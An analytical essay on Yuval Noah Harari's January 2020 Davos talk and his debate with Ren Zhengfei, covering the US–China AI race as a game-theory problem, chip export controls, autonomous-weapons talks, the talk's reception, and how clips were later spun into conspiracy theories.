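Harari argued that almost every country will say it doesn't want to build killer robots or genetically engineer babies. "We are the good guys", its leaders will say, but they can't trust their rivals, so they must do it first. Game theorists would recognise something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In this table 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the American result comes first:

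| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

Harari's good guys, however, say they would hold back if they could trust their rivals, which means they prefer shared restraint to racing alone. That swaps the 3s and 4s in the table, so a country that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to race. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt. Trust is enough to solve it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a country that trusts its rival to hold back still gains by racing. What a treaty would have to do depends heavily on which game governments are in, and Harari's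 remarks that week support both readings.

### The debate with Ren Zhengfei

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired the debate on 21 January. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist the year before. According to Huawei's transcript, Harari described an "imperial arms race" between state surveillance in China and surveillance capitalism in the United States, with no serious third player. Ren answered that technology is good, and said that people's fears of textile machines, steamships and trains had passed. Born shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima, he remembered that people feared the atomic bomb more than anything else when he was seven or eight. Atomic technology was later used for electricity and radiation therapy. He thought the AI of 2020 could not do as much harm as the bomb, and said that Huawei worked only on "weak AI" for limited tasks.

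Harari drew a different lesson from the bomb, which was that both sides in the Cold War could agree on rules because they recognised a common threat. He said many people think, "with some good reason", that an AI race can be won, so the temptation to win it and dominate the world is much bigger. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing while the other holds back. His argument is hard to reconcile with his statement two days later that it doesn't really matter who wins, though perhaps he meant that it matters only to the winner.

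Asked whether Washington or Beijing was keener to win, Harari said "Beijing and San Francisco", because Washington didn't fully understand what was happening. Ren said the Chinese government might not understand it either. He called China "just a toddler" in the science and computing that AI needs and thought the Americans worried too much, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He said the blacklist had done Huawei little harm because the company had spent more than ten years and hundreds of billions of yuan preparing. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei'* takes its title from his remark that America should be proud of the company, which had learned its management from American consultants. Ren said that in science "there is only one truth", so he did not expect the world to split into two technological systems.

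Harari gave autonomous weapons as the clearest example of a real arms race. Ren said he was no military expert, but that if everyone could make weapons, they would be "just like sticks", which is not reassuring. An audience member then doubted that there was a race at all. He said Chinese applications of AI were for civilian use and asked how this differed from ordinary commercial competition. Harari replied that conquering a country no longer takes weapons, and described the data colony. That answers the point about civilian use, but not the one about competition, which usually benefits customers. Anyone who calls this competition an arms race needs to explain why it is dangerous.

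The last questioner asked what power ordinary people have left. Ren thought technology was making them smarter and more capable. Harari said engineers could build tools that monitor governments and corporations for citizens. The Jerusalem Post's *The human mind is in danger of being hacked* credited this idea to Ren, apparently by mistake.

Harari gave a better answer about competition in an interview for Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race*. Suppose some countries let employers use an AI that analyses an applicant's entire life, while others reject it as stressful and discriminatory. If companies in the first group hire better people, companies elsewhere will press their own governments to allow it too. Privacy then disappears even though nobody is hostile or wants to dominate anyone. Europe's AI Act offers a partial test. It puts strict requirements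 on hiring software, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. The proposal would delay these requirements, not repeal them, but the pressure came from competition, as Harari expected.

He also told Axios that "nothing is really inevitable". He argued that the Cold War ended peacefully because America had persuaded enough people that it had everyone's interests in mind, and said he was now most worried about the loss of trust. On this view, the race is a stag hunt, which the rivals can end if they trust each other.

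### Chips, weapons and calls to slow down

Ren was wrong about the split, at least to the extent that governments can cause one. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Overseas data centres had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026). China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that technology already public through papers or open-source releases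 is exempt. Ren's "one truth" therefore still circulates, but the United States restricts access to the chips needed to use it. The American controls are also the nearest thing to foreign control over a country's AI, though they work through chips rather than the personal files on judges that Harari warned about.

After 13 years of slow talks on autonomous weapons, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The agreement is more progress than Harari's arms race logic would predict, though much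 less than he wanted.

Some people in the AI race have asked for help slowing it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. If the companies are sincere, they are in a stag hunt, in which each would slow down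 if it trusted the others to do the same, and a law binding all of them would solve their problem. But an American law cannot bind Chinese companies, so the race between the two countries would continue.

### The World Cup and the jungle

Harari proposed cooperation as the answer to the race, and he tried to make it acceptable to nationalists. He said that nationalism means loving one's compatriots and that protecting them now requires working with foreigners, so good nationalists must also be globalists. His model was the World Cup, where people are fiercely loyal to their own team, yet France can't play Croatia unless both accept the same rules.

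Football is an easy case, because there is no match without shared rules and a referee sees most of the fouls. A country that secretly breaks an agreement on AI may gain by it. Harari admitted that global rules would be "much more difficult than football", but they also differ in kind. For example, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, football's governing bodies suspended Russian teams within days, but Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution against the invasion.

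To show that the impossible can happen, Harari said humanity had already escaped "the jungle" of constant war. Most countries no longer dreamed of annexing their neighbours and could spend "maybe just about two percent" of their national income on defence. He named Russia as an exception, so its invasion of Ukraine doesn't refute him outright, and France and Germany are still not going to fight next year. But Finland and Sweden joined NATO after the invasion because they no longer thought a Russian attack implausible. Harari defined peace as the implausibility of war, so by his definition they no longer had peace with Russia.

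Military budgets have changed even more. World military spending reached $2.7 trillion in 2024, about 2.5 per cent of global output, after the steepest annual rise since at least 1988, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim for 5 per cent of national income by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and the rest for related spending such as infrastructure. Harari's comparison between war and suicide remains more accurate. Even in 2022, the deadliest year for organised violence since the Rwandan genocide, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted fewer than half as many deaths from it as there are suicides in a typical year.

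Harari had also warned that the global order would collapse within years if countries went on neglecting it, so he can count the invasion as a correct prediction. That makes his account hard to test, since he can cite peace as evidence of the escape and war as evidence of neglect. Neglect also doesn't explain Russia's actions very well, because Russia had already annexed Crimea in 2014, before the "My Country First" leaders he blamed came to power in Washington. The escape may also have been less secure than he thought. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from a lucky run.

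## How did Davos and later commentators receive the talk?

### The discussion with Rutte

Harari, Rutte and Gadiesh talked for about 25 minutes after the speech. The Forum's video has the whole exchange, but there seems to be no published transcript, and the written accounts give the topics without the answers. The course directory Class Central divides the video into chapters, and those after the speech include democracy, regulation, multilateralism, Europe, "US vs Europe" and "Orwell and Huxley". The last is presumably a reference to Orwell's vision of a state that rules by fear and Huxley's of one that rules by pleasure. Nuclear war also has a chapter, so the panel returned to at least one of the threats Harari had passed over. The headings don't show which rules Rutte favoured or whether he believed digital dictatorships could arise.

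Rutte, the politician on stage, was already dealing with the arms race that Harari described. Reuters had reported earlier that month that American officials were pressing his government to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machine to China. His government never licensed the sale.

### Coverage that week

Quartz's *Climate strike, going home, and news from elsewhere* (2020), a newsletter for delegates, named Harari the winner of day three. It credited him with "philosophical hard truths" and with drawing crowds to the Congress Center "for a third straight day". The prize was light-hearted, and Quartz's *Carbon negative, cat photos, and news from elsewhere* had given the previous day's to Prince Charles, partly for keeping a stiff upper lip. That issue, sent out on the morning of Harari's talk, also called the hacking of Bezos's phone the biggest talking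 point on the sidelines, so the audience would have understood his jokes about it.

The Forum advertised the talk as frightening. It headlined the text a "blistering warning" and wrote in its day-three highlights that Harari "was not reassuring". Its newsletter, which Owen (2020) reposted as *Top Davos stories; what we know about future jobs; education 4.0*, listed the text first under "Most shared". In *8 top stories from the week in Davos 2020*, Parker (2020) promised readers "a terrifying glimpse into what could happen if we get tech wrong". Two paragraphs later, she reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the biggest risk with AI was failing to use it, but she didn't discuss whether he or Harari was right.

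RBC was less impressed. Its dispatch opened with Harari but suggested that "the most significant speaker" might be Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. Merkel had described a plan to make Europe the first carbon-neutral continent, which would require new supply chains, new electricity grids and a different way of making steel. That ranking is sensible for a bank, because its clients would have to pay for Merkel's plans but could do little about the possibilities Harari described.

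The World Economic Forum's *Media Coverage* counted more than 197,000 media mentions of the meeting. Harari was not among the five people it listed as most talked about in the press, who were Donald Trump, Greta Thunberg, the American treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin, Ursula von der Leyen and Merkel. The Forum's *Digital Coverage* ranked Harari's debate with Ren third among the sessions livestreamed in China, with 619,000 plays. The Forum gave no such figure for the Thursday talk.

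There is very little evidence of what delegates thought of the talk. SBS's *From 'fortune tellers' to undercover plumbers*, an AFP report, mentioned "worried participants", but they were at Tuesday's debate, not at Harari's talk. Bloomberg News' *Leaving the Mountain* (2020), which summed up delegates' opinions at the end of the week, found them confident about the economy and fairly content with the prospect of Trump's re-election. It did not mention Harari. Axios (2020) reported that experts had discussed AI and global pandemics inside the conference rooms, while the mood in the hallways was "far lighter than last year". Delegates filled the hall and readers shared the text, but neither fact shows that the talk changed anyone's plans.

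Axios also noted that nobody asked about Bezos's phone when Saudi Arabia held a main-stage session on its upcoming G20 summit. Harari joked about the same incident in his talk, referring to a suspicious message from "some Prince".

### Why a warning about elites pleases elites

Harari had worried about his popularity with powerful people before this talk. In the autumn of 2018 the reporter Nellie Bowles followed him around Silicon Valley for The New York Times (2018). Netflix's head, Reed Hastings, gave him a dinner, Bill Gates praised his new book, and Alphabet's research division X invited him to speak. Harari wondered whether they embraced his message because it was "not threatening to them". He said that, as a rule of thumb from history, if elites coddle someone, it must mean that person doesn't want to frighten them and can become "the intellectual entertainment".

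*Hacking Humans* (2020), which the wealth management firm Kaiser Partner wrote for its clients after the Davos talk, repeats Harari's warnings about a useless class, an arms race and digital dictatorships without objecting to any of them. It also invites readers to contact the firm for portfolio advice.

John Battelle, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, replied to Bowles's article with a theory in Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware*. He wrote that Harari's readers in the technology industry "all believe we'll be members of that tiny ruling class". He called this belief "mathematically impossible" but said it was easier than fixing the problems in front of them. Battelle had spent nearly three decades in Silicon Valley and included himself in the "we", but he offered no other evidence and was guessing at other people's motives.

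At Davos, Harari answered people who expect to be on the winning side by saying that a surveillance state watches its own elite most closely. This should worry a minister or chief executive in a dictatorship, but it is less worrying for whoever owns the surveillance system. Battelle's readers were picturing themselves as the owners.

He had been harsher in San Francisco, where Bowles heard him speak to a sold-out theatre of 3,500. He explained there why he thought irrelevance was worse than exploitation. Workers who revolted a century ago knew that their rulers "can't shoot all of us because they need us", but people whom nobody needs have no such protection. "You're totally expendable", he told the audience. He left this argument out at Davos, where he was speaking to people who might one day treat others as expendable.

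Whom he blamed probably matters more. Harari criticised the American president, countries that undermine cooperation and unnamed people who want to be a new Stalin. He mentioned Facebook, Google and other technology companies, but didn't accuse them of doing anything wrong. He called for leaders to cooperate, which the Forum exists to encourage, and ended by hoping that humanity could rely on "the leaders assembled here". An executive could agree with all of this without having to do anything.

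Thunberg, by contrast, told the same meeting that it had "knowingly" brought about climate chaos. She objected to fossil fuel subsidies and investments, and Mnuchin said she should get an economics degree before giving advice. The Forum also invited Thunberg and gave her plenty of publicity, which limits the comparison. But an oil company can estimate what it would lose if investors did as she asked, while Harari didn't describe his "some global rules" on AI in enough detail for anyone to estimate their cost.

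His warnings may also have helped the companies he was warning about. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its products but calls the products terrible instead of wonderful. Harari's claim that companies will soon know people better than people know themselves fits this description well, since an advertising company could use the same alarming claim to promote its services.

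None of these explanations rules out sincerity. Harari thought some of his admirers in the industry were frightened by the effects of their own work. He and his publisher told Bowles that the younger employees at X worried about making society less free, while the executives generally thought they were doing good. If the executives at Davos were similar, they may have thought the warning was true and important but applied to somebody else.

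### Is Harari a "science populist"?

Besides her objections about emotions and genes, Narayanan makes a broader charge in her Current Affairs article. She calls Harari a "science populist", meaning a gifted storyteller who builds sensational stories on scientific facts and removes most of the doubt. She argues that such writers spread misinformation, promote false crises and present themselves as having the answers. Her evidence comes from his books, essays and interviews in general, and the Davos talk fits only part of the charge.

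The part about doubt fits. On Tuesday, according to The Sociable's *Tech arms race 'will give corporations, governments the ability to hack'* (2020), Harari predicted that some corporations and governments would soon be able to hack human beings, but he also asked whether "Huawei or Facebook or the government or whoever" could already do it to millions of people. On Thursday, he repeated the prediction without the question. The part about having the answers fits less well, because Harari offered almost no solutions. A more common complaint might be that he raised the alarm and left the details to others.

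The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li defended Harari in Bowles's article. She said of the dinner with Hastings, where academics and executives argued about data collection and longer lifespans, that Harari's book could "bring these people together at a table, and that is his contribution". This is the best argument for a generalist. A labour economist can estimate how many drivers might lose their jobs, and a psychologist can judge how well a sensor detects anger, but a prime minister has to think about both, along with chips, trade and war. Somebody has to consider these questions together, and a specialist working that far outside his field would make mistakes too.

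Li's defence works better for Harari's questions than for his assertions. "Who should control data about our bodies?" is worth asking even if today's bracelets read emotions badly. But Harari also told an audience of heads of government that a bracelet will show "what you actually feel", which is a factual claim, and some of them could buy the bracelets. A government that believed him might ban emotion recognition, or it might order bracelets and punish people based on bad readings. Narayanan is right that such errors matter more when the listeners are powerful. Harari should therefore check his claims with specialists, as he had tried to do from the stage on Tuesday, but generalists need not keep away from Davos.

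### From a warning to a plot

The talk later drew a more hostile audience. In June 2020 the Forum launched an initiative called the Great Reset, and conspiracy theorists claimed that a global elite was using the Covid pandemic to take control of everyone. Short clips of Harari suited this story because he had spoken from the Forum's stage about useless people, surveillance of the body and redesigned humans. A viewer who saw only a clip could mistake him for an official announcing a plan.

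Quoted alone, Harari's statement that people "should get used to the idea" that they are no longer mysterious souls but "hackable animals" sounds like an instruction. In the sentence before it, he predicts that some corporations and governments will soon be able to hack everybody. Three sentences after it, he warns that in the hands of a new Stalin this power would produce "the worst totalitarian regime in human history". A clip without those sentences makes Harari seem to promote the digital dictatorship he opposes. His phrasing contributed to the misreading, because he often says "we" when he means humanity or whoever holds power, and a suspicious listener can easily take it to mean the Forum.

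The clips also come from different years and events, and people who share them often credit all of them to Davos:

| What Harari says in the clip | Where it comes from | What he was discussing |
|---|---|---|
| People are "no longer mysterious souls" | Davos talk, 23 January 2020 | The danger of digital dictatorships |
| Hacking human beings is "the really big thing" | Debate with Ren, 21 January 2020 | The arms race between China and the United States |
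| Beings more different from us than Neanderthals will dominate the earth | Davos talk, 24 January 2018 | Engineered bodies and minds |
| Humanity could split into different species | Davos talk, 24 January 2018 | Too few people owning too much data |
| "Drugs and computer games" may occupy useless people | Conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the website Edge, 2015 | Life after mass unemployment |
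| "We just don't need the vast majority of the population" | Interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, 2022 | Why many people feel left out of the future |

The Sociable quoted the 2018 lines next to the 2020 ones in its report on the debate, but told readers which year they came from. Clips on social media usually omit the year. The phrase "hackable animals" doesn't reliably show the date either, because Harari had already used it in a Guardian essay in September 2018.

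Fact-checkers who traced such clips to their sources found that Harari was describing or warning about these developments, not announcing Forum policy. Many posts call him the "top adviser" to Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, but the Forum told the fact-checkers that he is neither its adviser nor its employee. The denial is accurate, although the Forum has repeatedly given Harari a stage, published his speech and promoted it to its readers.

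That still doesn't make his predictions the Forum's plan. In the same week, the Forum also hosted Trump, who dismissed "prophets of doom", Thunberg, whom he apparently had in mind, and Pichai, who thought the main danger was using AI too little. They could not all have been announcing the same programme. Both the conspiracy theorists and Battelle's hopeful executives assume that the people in the hall will end up running the future Harari described, but he told those people that most of them would be under surveillance.

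In 2023 the same thing happened with an interview unrelated to Davos. Harari told a Portuguese journalist in Lisbon that AI could write a new Bible, and websites reported that the Forum was calling for AI to rewrite scripture. Fact-checkers found no such call from him or the Forum. Harari did make a similar prediction about religion at Davos in January 2026, as Digital Watch recorded, but it was still a warning.
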